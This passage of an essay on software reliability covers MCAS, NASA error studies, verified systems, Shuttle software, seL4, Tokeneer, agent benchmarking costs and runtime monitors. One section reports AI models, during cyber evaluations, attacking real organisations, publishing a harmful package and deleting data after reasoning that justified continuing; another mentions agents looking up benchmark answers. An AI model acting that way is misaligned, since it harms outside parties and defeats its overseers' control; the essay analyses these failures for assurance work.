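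The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But they cut the power only after several activations, and the captain briefly restored it before cutting it again. Evidence that some crews could cope was not enough to justify relying on pilots when the hazard could destroy the aircraft. The specification was also only one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors.

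Boeing's redesign relies less on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its strength is limited so that the crew can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. The last two limits would help even if both sensors gave the same wrong reading. The FAA's review (2021) treats the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

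### Where serious faults begin

Two crashes are too few to show how common such faults are. In 1993, Robyn Lutz published a study of software errors that NASA's engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to acolyer's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

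In about half of these, the necessary function was present but behaved wrongly. Lutz also looked for the human mistake behind each error. For most types of error, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those safety-related cases the requirement was missing. Faults at interfaces, where one component exchanges data or commands with another, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design phase.

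None of these errors were found until engineers tested the components together. Earlier tests would have caught many simple coding mistakes, so the study probably overstates the share of all faults that begin with requirements. This bias has less effect on the comparison between serious and harmless errors, because both kinds had gone undetected in the same earlier tests. A later review published by NASA (2013) also traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors.

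A missing requirement is hard to find because testers usually work from the same specification as programmers, so no test covers it. If several teams write separate versions from that specification, they will probably all leave it out. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) adds that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. Lutz recommends asking for "defensive design", such as checks that reject impossible inputs, which can help even when nobody has predicted where a bad input will come from.

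### Bugs around a proof

Even a formal proof relies on assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined where these go wrong. They studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

- **Connecting code (11 bugs):** This unproven code links the proven part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request. When it returned only part of one, the server crashed.
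- **Verification tools (3 bugs):** Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- **Specifications (2 bugs):** One check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true, so it could never fail.

Another fault in Verdi occurred when a restarting server could not open a file of saved data. The server treated the file as nonexistent, even if the real cause was a temporary shortage of memory, and then answered requests as if none of the earlier operations had happened. An agent can make a similar mistake by misreading an error message.

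The second specification bug was in IronFleet. Its servers recognised duplicate requests and ignored the extra copies. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this function by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A shop using the altered program could refund a customer twice if the network delivered the request twice. The developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this function and that the program using IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. They had proved linearizability, which roughly means that many servers behave like one, and did not take it to include protection against duplicates. The specification matched their understanding of the term, but a user who understood it differently would have expected a guarantee that the proof did not provide.

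The study is also good evidence for formal verification. In more than eight months, the researchers found no mistakes in how the systems carried out their protocols, the complicated rules by which servers agree, while mature systems without proofs had many. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail, but they show where to test. Most of the bugs were in, or directly involved, a few hundred lines at the edges, and the researchers' own test tools could detect 13 of them. Disabling a function, as they did with IronFleet, is a useful check on any specification, because if the proof still passes, it does not cover that function.

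### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

Agents that interpret instructions can also act on false assumptions about their surroundings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a more detailed assessment. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target.

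| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | That it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| An internal research model | That it had reached a complete copy of the internet | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That its target was a real company but part of the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records |
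| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Entered outside systems after it failed to abort the task |

The setup was at fault. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration made that false, and no prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As with the MCAS sensor, one fault disabled two protections, because the misconfiguration both removed the barrier around the exercise and made the model's information about that barrier wrong. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

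In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called their surroundings simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and said it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now identifies two faults in the models' judgement: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

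The evidence for faulty judgement is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same tool results without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Researchers also restarted the run from various points and added clearer signs that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

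The models' behaviour is partly excusable, because it is reasonable to trust an operator's description in the prompt at first, but that trust should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99% likely, and the model then finds three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and are now about 10 to 1 against it. Even a 10% chance that the systems were real would have been a good reason to stop before attacking them.

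The models' judgement also affected the outcome, since different models behaved differently in the same conditions. In a simulated version of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the figures may not predict what they would do on real systems. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

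### Inferring what people mean

A capable agent might not need a complete specification, because it could work out what people probably want and ask when unsure, as an experienced clerk would. A clerk clearing out old records would know not to delete disputed orders, and a language model might well infer the same.

Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often. The newer models took harmful actions less often, which suggests that judgement can improve with training. In the experiments on cheating in teams, Opus 5.5 also reported the faulty test instead of copying a cheat.

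But Opus 4.7 had also inferred its operator's intent in the original incident, and got it wrong. It treated a real company as a permitted target because the company shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise. It almost never questioned this conclusion, so an instruction to ask when unsure might not have helped. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar problem on GAIA, where newer models had become no better at telling their successes from their failures. Asking also requires someone to answer, but no person took part during these runs, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to abandon its task.

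An agent that asks more questions makes fewer mistakes but takes up more of people's time. Suppose an agent would misread 20 of the 1,000 instructions it gets each day if it never asked about them. It might prevent 15 of these mistakes by asking about the 50 instructions it is least sure about. Preventing four more could require another 250 questions, because the remaining mistakes are in instructions that seem clear to the agent. A manager who gets 300 questions a day may start to approve the agent's suggestions without reading them.

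Flexible interpretation also makes an agent harder to test. If the rule is to delete orders that closed more than ten years ago, a tester can try orders that closed just under, exactly and just over ten years ago. If the agent decides what "old" means, its choice may depend on a note in a customer's file or on an earlier conversation. The tester then has to decide the right answer for each context, and reasonable people may disagree. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a system trained on people's past judgements could match all of them and still differ on new cases.

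The shop can have the agent write the rule and ordinary code apply it. For example, the agent might propose deleting the 41,200 orders that closed before 2016, except any still in dispute. The manager can check the date and the number before approving the rule, and testers can try it on a copy of the database. This lets people see how the agent interpreted its instructions before any orders are deleted, but the manager could still overlook a missing exception, such as one for the old orders that the fraud agent needs.

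## What assurance costs

Somebody has to spend time checking the deletion rule before the agent applies it. Engineers call such work assurance, meaning the work of producing justified confidence that a system is reliable or safe enough. For the refund shop, it could include:

- finding out the requirements, such as how long the tax office wants records kept
- reviewing the specification, the design and the code
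- running tests, and working out the right answers to compare with the results
- paying someone outside the team to check the work
- proving the most important properties mathematically
- recording which test covers which requirement and why each change was made
- repeating the affected work after every change

The last item makes assurance a running cost, because the shop pays for it as long as it keeps changing the agent.

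### Complexity, effort and reliability

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) examined how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available to develop it. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates:

1. Other things being equal, a more complex project is harder to make reliable.
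2. Programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find and fix.
3. Every budget is finite.

A formula that fits the first two is R = e^(−kCt/E), where R is the probability of running for time t without a failure, C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. The failure rate is therefore kC/E.

Suppose a program has a 99% chance of running for a month without a failure, so kCt/E is about 0.01. If its complexity doubles and the effort stays the same, kCt/E rises to 0.02, so the program fails twice as often and its chance of a month without failure falls to 98%. Getting back to 99% takes twice the original effort, and reaching 99.9% takes about 20 times the original effort.

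Sha's formula is not the only one that fits the postulates. If the failure rate fell with the square of the effort, or with its square root, a more complex program would still be less reliable and the last bugs would still take the most effort to remove. But cutting the failure rate to a tenth would take about 3 times the effort with the square and 100 times with the square root, compared with 10 times in Sha's formula. Researchers also have no agreed unit for complexity, and the measures they have tried predict faults poorly. The formula is useful for comparing ways to spend a budget, but it can't predict how often a particular program will fail.

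The slides compare a single program with several versions that vote, assuming that failure rate is inversely proportional to effort. If three versions split a fixed budget equally, each fails three times as often as the single program would. The slides conclude that voting is no more reliable, but the result depends on the single program's reliability. Suppose the versions fail independently. If the single program has a 10% chance of failing during a mission, each cheaper version has a 27% chance, and a majority of them fails 18% of the time. If the single program has a 1% chance, each cheaper version has a 3% chance, and a majority fails only 0.26% of the time. Once all three versions share a third or more of their failures, voting has no advantage at any level of reliability. Sha's own proposal was to pair a complex program with a simple backup.

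### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best-known example of expensive, reliable software. NASA first expected it to cost about $20 million but spent about $200 million. NASA made more than 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981.

By the 1990s, most of the work on the Space Shuttle's software was maintenance. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes a contractor's group of 260 people with a budget of $35 million a year and a program of 420,000 lines. That is about $83 a year for every line, changed or not. The specifications filled 40,000 pages. One upgrade, which let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, affected 6,366 lines and needed 2,500 pages of specifications, or about one page for every two and a half lines.

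The $35 million covers only part of the cost. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) puts all development and assurance of the flight software at about $100 million a year. The Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) counts a further 1.4 million lines of code for building, testing and simulating the flight program. This code had to meet the same standard, because a faulty simulator can hide a fault in the software it tests. NASA then spent six to nine months checking each release before it flew.

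In return, NASA got software with very few errors. The 11 versions before Fishman's article had 17 errors in total, and the last three had one each. Programmers still made many mistakes, so much of the money paid for finding them. The group found 99.9% of its errors before delivery, or roughly 1,500 per version if that figure applies to all 11.

The program had bugs, although Fishman called it bug-free. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), a review by an engineer who had tested the software, reports that the program still contained over 300 undiscovered errors when the Shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, though software did not cause that accident. One error, which testers found six weeks after the accident, had flown on at least 24 missions. If the crew had needed a certain kind of emergency abort within a second and a half of switching the fuel supply,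 the steering jets would have had no fuel, and the backup software could not have fixed the problem. By the last flights, NASA put the chance of a catastrophic software failure during ascent at 1 in 4,400, which is remarkably low for such a machine but much higher than one in a billion.

The money was also spent unevenly. In 1993, the National Research Council found that the contractors' inspections paid little attention to abnormal situations, although rare conditions were the leading cause of problems in late testing. NASA's Shuttle office wanted to stop paying an independent contractor $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the total, to check the software because it thought the reduction in risk didn't justify the cost. The council's committee concluded that the process was inadequate without this check, and NASA kept the check.

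### Aviation's list of tasks

Airliner makers follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more work on software whose failure could do more harm. Level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophe, must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

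Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the refund program issues a refund if the order was paid for and the item is either broken or lost. One test can run the line of code that issues the refund, and two can cover both outcomes, but showing the separate effect of each of the three conditions takes at least four. A decision with 20 conditions needs at least 21 tests, though testing every combination would take about a million.

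The number of tests is therefore manageable, and much of the expense comes from the work around them. Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, explain any code that no test reaches, and update the records after a change.

### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe proofs that this code does what its specification requires, that the compiled program matches the C code, and that the kernel enforces its access rules. The proof of the C code alone took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

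According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel took about 25 person-years to design, document, build and verify. That total includes a lot of new research, tools and libraries. Verifying the kernel itself took about 12 person-years, and the group estimates that it could repeat the whole project in less than 10.

The group's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at less than $400 a line, or at most about $3.5 million, excluding the one-off tools. Experienced people developed an earlier kernel, Pistachio, in a similar university setting without proofs for a third to a half as much per line. By this comparison, the proof and the extra care it required doubled or tripled the cost per line.

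Trustworthy Systems also compares proof favourably with certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for product security with seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb puts the sixth level at $1,000 a line, which would have come to $8.7 million for seL4 and provided less assurance than the proof. This compares one project's engineering costs with a rough figure for a complete certification, so some of the gap may be paperwork and outside evaluation that the $400 does not include.

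### Tokeneer and the case that care saves money

Praxis, a British company, argued that careful construction need not cost more. The US National Security Agency hired it to test this on part of Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room by checking a smartcard and a fingerprint. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports how the project's time was spent.

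| Work | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| Specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design | 39.0 | 15% |
| Code and proof of the core | 75.4 | 29% |
| System test | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |
| Total | 260.0 | 100% |

The security-critical core had 9,939 lines in SPARK, a restricted programming language that lets tools prove properties of the code. Praxis wrote another 3,697 lines of support software using ordinary methods. An independent company then simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. It found no critical or major failures, and the only two failures it counted were omissions from the user manual. It concluded with 90% confidence that reliability was above 0.9999.

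Barnes and colleagues give a productivity of 38 lines a day for the core and 88 for the support software. The core figure is based on all 260 days, including the 41.6 spent on the support software. Without those days, the core rate is about 46 lines a day, about half that of the support software. The remaining days still include all the management, requirements and acceptance work, and excluding that too gives about 64 lines a day. The careful method therefore took between 1.4 and 2 times as long per line as ordinary work by the same company, a modest increase given the result.

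The total also excludes the time an independent company spent on most of the testing. Barnes and colleagues note that 25% is a more normal share for testing on Praxis projects. At that share, Tokeneer would have taken about 333 days, or 30 lines a day for the core.

Barnes and colleagues cite other studies for their claim that the method costs less per line than traditional development. The Tokeneer project could not test that claim because no second team built the same system in the usual way. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, later listed four defects found in the code since delivery, and the programmer behind *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) examined a small part of the code and was not impressed. Four defects is still only 0.4 per thousand lines. Fishman's figure for commercial programs comparable to the Shuttle's, 5,000 errors in 420,000 lines, is about 12 per thousand.

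Any saving has to come from avoiding later work. A 2010 National Academies report cites estimates that testing typically makes up 20% to 30% of a project's cost, not counting the rework it leads to. Rework caused by poor architecture and neglected risks adds roughly 18% to the cost of a project of 10,000 lines and 91% to the cost of one of 10 million. If careful design added 30% to the cost of each project and prevented all of that rework, it would lose money on the small project and save a great deal on the large one. Tokeneer and seL4 each have about 10,000 lines, the size at which the saving should be smallest. But proof is least tested on large projects, and Barnes and colleagues leave open whether their method works for very large systems or for people outside Praxis.

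### The price of one more nine

Engineers often say that each extra nine of reliability costs more than the last. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, one improvement may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. Part of the cost is spare machines, and the rest is engineers' time that could have gone into new features.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a different rule in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the work a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of effort. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved only the first nine. In about five years at Tesla, the team added two or three more.

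The table shows how much these rules differ in the total effort they imply for each level of reliability. It sets the effort for the first nine to 1 and treats each of Google's improvements as one nine.

| Rule | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: every nine takes the same work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sha's formula: failure rate proportional to 1/effort | 1 | about 10 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
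| Google's figure, if it applied every time | 1 | 101 | 10,101 | 1,010,101 |

None of the three is based on published measurements. Sha's formula is an assumption. Google cites experience and says only that an improvement "may" cost that much. Karpathy was recalling one project. He was unsure whether it had gained two nines or three, and he did not say whether the nines applied to miles, trips or something else.

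Some of the disagreement may come from whether estimates count only repairs or also testing. In the experiment that Butler and Finelli used, each repair cut a program's failure probability by a factor of about four, so each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failure probability) took fewer than two repairs, however reliable the program already was. That matches Karpathy's rule. But each remaining fault was also about four times as rare as the one before, so testers would need about four times as long to find it. Demonstrating each additional nine also takes ten times as many failure-free trials. A carmaker whose customers already drive millions of miles can collect many of those rare events at little extra cost, but costs rise much more steeply for a company that has to pay for every test run.

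The cost of reliability also depends on the method used to improve it. If two servers fail independently and each is available 99% of the time, adding the second raises availability from 99% to 99.99% for the price of one more server. Adding a second copy of a program does not protect against a design fault, because both copies contain the same fault.

Each additional nine of reliability is usually worth less than the one before. In Google's example, a service that earns $1 million and improves from 99.9% to 99.99% recovers 0.09% of its revenue, or $900. The next nine would recover only $90. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy's rule holds, each one returns less for that work. Users may not notice the improvement either, since Google measured typical error rates of between 0.01% and 1% on internet connections.

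An extra nine of reliability was worth much more for the Shuttle. Fishman valued the equipment at $4 billion, so a 1 in 4,400 chance of losing it on a flight meant an expected loss of about $900,000. Another nine would have cut that loss by about $800,000, not counting the lives of the crew.

Parts of a single system can differ greatly in value. Google suggests offering one storage service in two grades, one with spare capacity for users who need quick answers and one with much less for those who run large background jobs. The second grade may cost as little as 10% to 50% of the first. In the refund shop, the record of payments might warrant several more nines of reliability than the text of the apology.

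### What AI makes cheaper

Language models can write code, tests and proofs for a small fraction of what an engineer's time costs. They are especially useful for proofs, because a separate checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model or read a 200,000-line proof. The model can try again after each rejection and repair the proof when the code changes.

Tokeneer's timesheet gives a rough limit on the saving. If AI had written the core, its proofs and the support software at no cost, the project would have taken 143 person-days instead of 260, and its price would have fallen by 45%. If AI had also done the design, 104 person-days would remain for requirements, specification, system test, management and acceptance. The possible saving is larger where proof takes up most of the budget. For a kernel like seL4, free proofs could bring the price down towards that of an unverified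 kernel, which costs a third to a half as much, and AI could also make the ordinary code cheaper.

People still have to decide what the program should do. Tokeneer's formal specification ran to about 100 pages of Z, a notation based on set theory, with English text alongside. The customer's reviewers knew the subject, but most didn't know Z, so they worked with one person who was fluent in it. Barnes and colleagues report that people can learn to read Z adequately in a few days, but that learning to write it well takes longer. AI could write the specification, but a reviewer who can't read it can't notice a missing requirement. IronFleet's developers left protection against duplicate requests out of their specification, and a valid proof did not reveal the omission.

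A formal specification can be much shorter than the code. Tokeneer had about one page of specification for every 100 lines of its core, so the specification was less work to read than the program. This helps only with requirements that someone can state exactly, such as a limit on total refunds. Nobody has an exact definition of a fair reply to an angry customer, so the agent's judgement on that still needs testing.

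Lowering the cost of writing code can also make a system less reliable. In Sha's formula, if a team uses AI to double a program's complexity but people spend the same time on assurance, the program's failure rate doubles. To prevent this, the team would have to put some of the savings into checking the code.

### Paying to test an agent

Running an ordinary program again costs almost nothing, but each run of an AI agent uses a paid model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 a run, although the models' prices per token differed by more than a factor of 100.

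*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of this leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800 in model fees. Attempting every task five times, as in the Princeton study of consistency, would raise that to about $4,000.

These prices are modest for comparing agents, but showing high reliability takes many more runs. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which cost about $5,500 at $1.84 each. If the shop updates its agent every two weeks and tests each version from scratch, it pays about $144,000 a year. Supporting a claim of one in a million would cost about $5.5 million for each version. Simple refunds may well be cheaper to test than the leaderboard's tasks, and model prices change, but the second claim would still cost about a thousand times as much to support as the first.

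Benchmarking requires staff time and engineering work as well as model fees. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared test system, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks. They cut the running time to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines, which they describe as a significant engineering project.

Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, as in the Princeton study. Others booked a flight with the wrong credit card, which would be far more serious with a real customer. The records came to about 115,000 tokens a run, roughly the length of a novel, including some text that the harness sent more than once. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of four benchmarks and found that one of the agents they had paid to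 test on τ-bench had been given leaked data, so they had to discard its results.

Spending more on each run does not reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer made it less accurate in most of the cases they tested. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 30% of tasks, while the company's smaller o4-mini succeeded on 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

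A shop might also have to repeat its tests even when it has changed nothing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an address without notice, and that some resellers may serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. An agent could pass 3,000 tests on Monday and run on a different model by Friday. The code that enforces a refund limit stays the same when the model changes, so its tests and proofs remain valid.

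## Keeping the critical part small and checking the rest at run time

Engineers can build whole systems around small, fixed pieces of code like the one that enforces the refund limit. They put the functions that must never fail into a part small enough to examine completely, and let that part overrule the complex one, rather than trying to make every part highly reliable.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

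Sha's Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified or know thoroughly, and a monitor that chooses between them.

Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second. At speed v and braking rate a, stopping takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 2 metres. The combinations of speed and distance from which the simple controller can still stop in time form the recovery region. Ten times a second, the system does the following:

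1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, a tenth of a second later.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the robot from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.
5. Once the robot is well inside the recovery region again, the complex controller can resume.

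When the robot is 2.5 metres from a shelf, continuing would leave 2.3 metres, which is enough room to stop. At 2.1 metres, continuing would leave only 1.9 metres, which is too little, so the simple controller brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the shelf. A real design would add a margin for slippery floors, slow brakes and inaccurate sensors.

The monitor doesn't determine whether the robot is heading for the right shelf. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that the command is safe to carry out if the system can recover from the result.

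Some tasks allow a stronger guarantee because a program can check whether the result is correct. In Sha's example, a slow, verified sorting program backs up a fast, unverified one. Checking that a million items are in order takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with the slow program, which uses bubble sort, can take 500 billion. The system uses the fast program's result if it arrives on time and passes the check, and otherwise uses the slow program. Checking the order would not reveal missing items, so a small verified component lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or remove any. The output is then always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

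The Boeing 777 applies the same idea to flight. Its normal controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747. Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because those laws had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

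The design works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and both always run on time. An agent that can edit the file containing its own refund limit violates the first condition.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Their main guide is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM wrote with drones in mind. It describes a design in which four trusted components surround an untrusted "complex function": an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch that determines which function's commands take effect.

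The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one marks limits that the aircraft must never cross, and the inner one is the threshold at which the monitor switches to a recovery function. If a drone must stay below 120 metres and could climb another 8 metres after the switch before it levels off, the threshold can be no higher than 112 metres. If the drone then returns below the threshold, the complex function can take over again. If it stays between the two boundaries, the recovery function keeps control and the drone is still safe. If it crosses the outer boundary, the arrangement has failed.

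US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the untrusted complex function. Hitting the ground has been the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to Singletary, Cohen and colleagues' *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), partly because strong acceleration can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

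The trusted components are expensive because, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, they must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The approach saves money because that level applies to much less code. Companies can also upgrade the complex function with few changes to the original approval. Easier upgrades may be the greater benefit for AI agents, whose test record loses much of its value with every model update.

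The system is protected only in conditions where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor works in 90% of conditions and the recovery function in 85%, both work in between 75% and 85% of conditions. Designers have to cover the remaining conditions or, as Nagarajan and colleagues put it, disallow operation in them.

The monitor also needs reliable inputs. If the warehouse robot's monitor relies on the neural network to detect obstacles, it will miss every obstacle that the network misses. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that engineers may then have to assure the complex function to the same level as the monitor, which removes much of the benefit of having a separate monitor. Giving the monitor its own laser scanner would avoid this problem.

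Switching suddenly to a recovery function often means abandoning the task, so Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual method on a modified F-16. Their software keeps predicting whether a backup manoeuvre could hold the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it gives more weight to the backup's commands and less to the pilot's. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone would support a claim no better than one failure in five, so most of the confidence has to come from the method's mathematical proof, which assumes an accurate model of the aircraft.

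Such models can be wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe tests of a robotic arm for catching space debris, in which runtime monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

### How much a monitor helps

A wrong action takes effect only if the complex part makes a mistake and the monitor misses it. Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong refund on one order in 100, and the monitor would miss a wrong refund on one order in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a wrong refund goes out on one order in 100,000.

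Supporting the claim by testing the agent and monitor together would take about 300,000 orders without a failure. Testing them separately takes far less, roughly 300 orders for the agent and 3,000 planted mistakes for the monitor, but it does not show that their failures are independent. If both go wrong on the same mixed-currency orders, the agent may get wrong every order that the monitor would get wrong. Wrong refunds would then go out on one order in 1,000, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. Even if only a tenth of the monitor's failures overlap with the agent's in this way, the rate is about one in 9,000.

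ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. An agent that errs on one order in 10 would send ten times as many wrong refunds past the same monitor as an agent that errs on one in 100. It would also trigger ten times as many justified alarms, and someone has to deal with each one.

False alarms add to that work. If the shop handles 1,000 orders a day, the original agent proposes about 10 wrong refunds. If the monitor also stops 5% of the agent's correct decisions, a clerk receives about 60 alarms, and five out of six are false. Checking them at two minutes each takes two hours a day, compared with 33 hours to check every order. But a clerk who finds that most alarms are false may start approving them carelessly. If the clerk lets through just one in ten of the wrong refunds, one goes out every day, or one per 1,000 orders, even though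 the monitor almost never misses a mistake.

A false alarm can itself cause harm. A robot that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and misleading health checks made the AWS outage worse. ASTM therefore tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. A more cautious threshold usually catches more real problems but produces more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how harmful missed problems and false alarms are.

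### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying failure rates requires evidence of independence, which is hard to obtain for two programs that both have faults. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to avoid this problem when one of the two is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. The complex channel fails on a share p of demands. The simple channel may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs, and q is the probability that it is not. Their argument has four steps:

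1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. A system failure therefore requires the complex channel to fail and the simple channel to be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. A demand that defeats the complex channel therefore provides no information about it.
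4. The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p × q.

Two ordinary channels do not allow the third step, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands.

The idea was developed from the protection system at Sizewell B, where the software has about 100,000 lines and a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. If assessors were 99% sure that its hard-wired backup had no design faults, the upper bound on both failing together would be one in 100,000 demands, leaving aside failures caused by worn-out hardware.

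The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the backup always works, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. Nobody could observe the average as a failure rate at the plant. It is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to run the plant, but if the backup turns out to be imperfect, the system could still fail as often as once in 1,000 demands.

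Assessors also cannot measure the 99% by counting failures. They have to judge it from proofs, tests without a single failure, and the simplicity of the design. A proof is not enough by itself, because the specification may be mistaken. If the channel fails even once, it is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace all of it.

A mistaken requirement could make both channels fail at once, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound roughly C + p × q. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In the example, this doubles the bound to two in 100,000. If the assessors then became ten times as sure of the backup, the bound would fall only to 1.1 in 100,000, because the common causes would remain. At that point, they would gain more by checking the requirements again.

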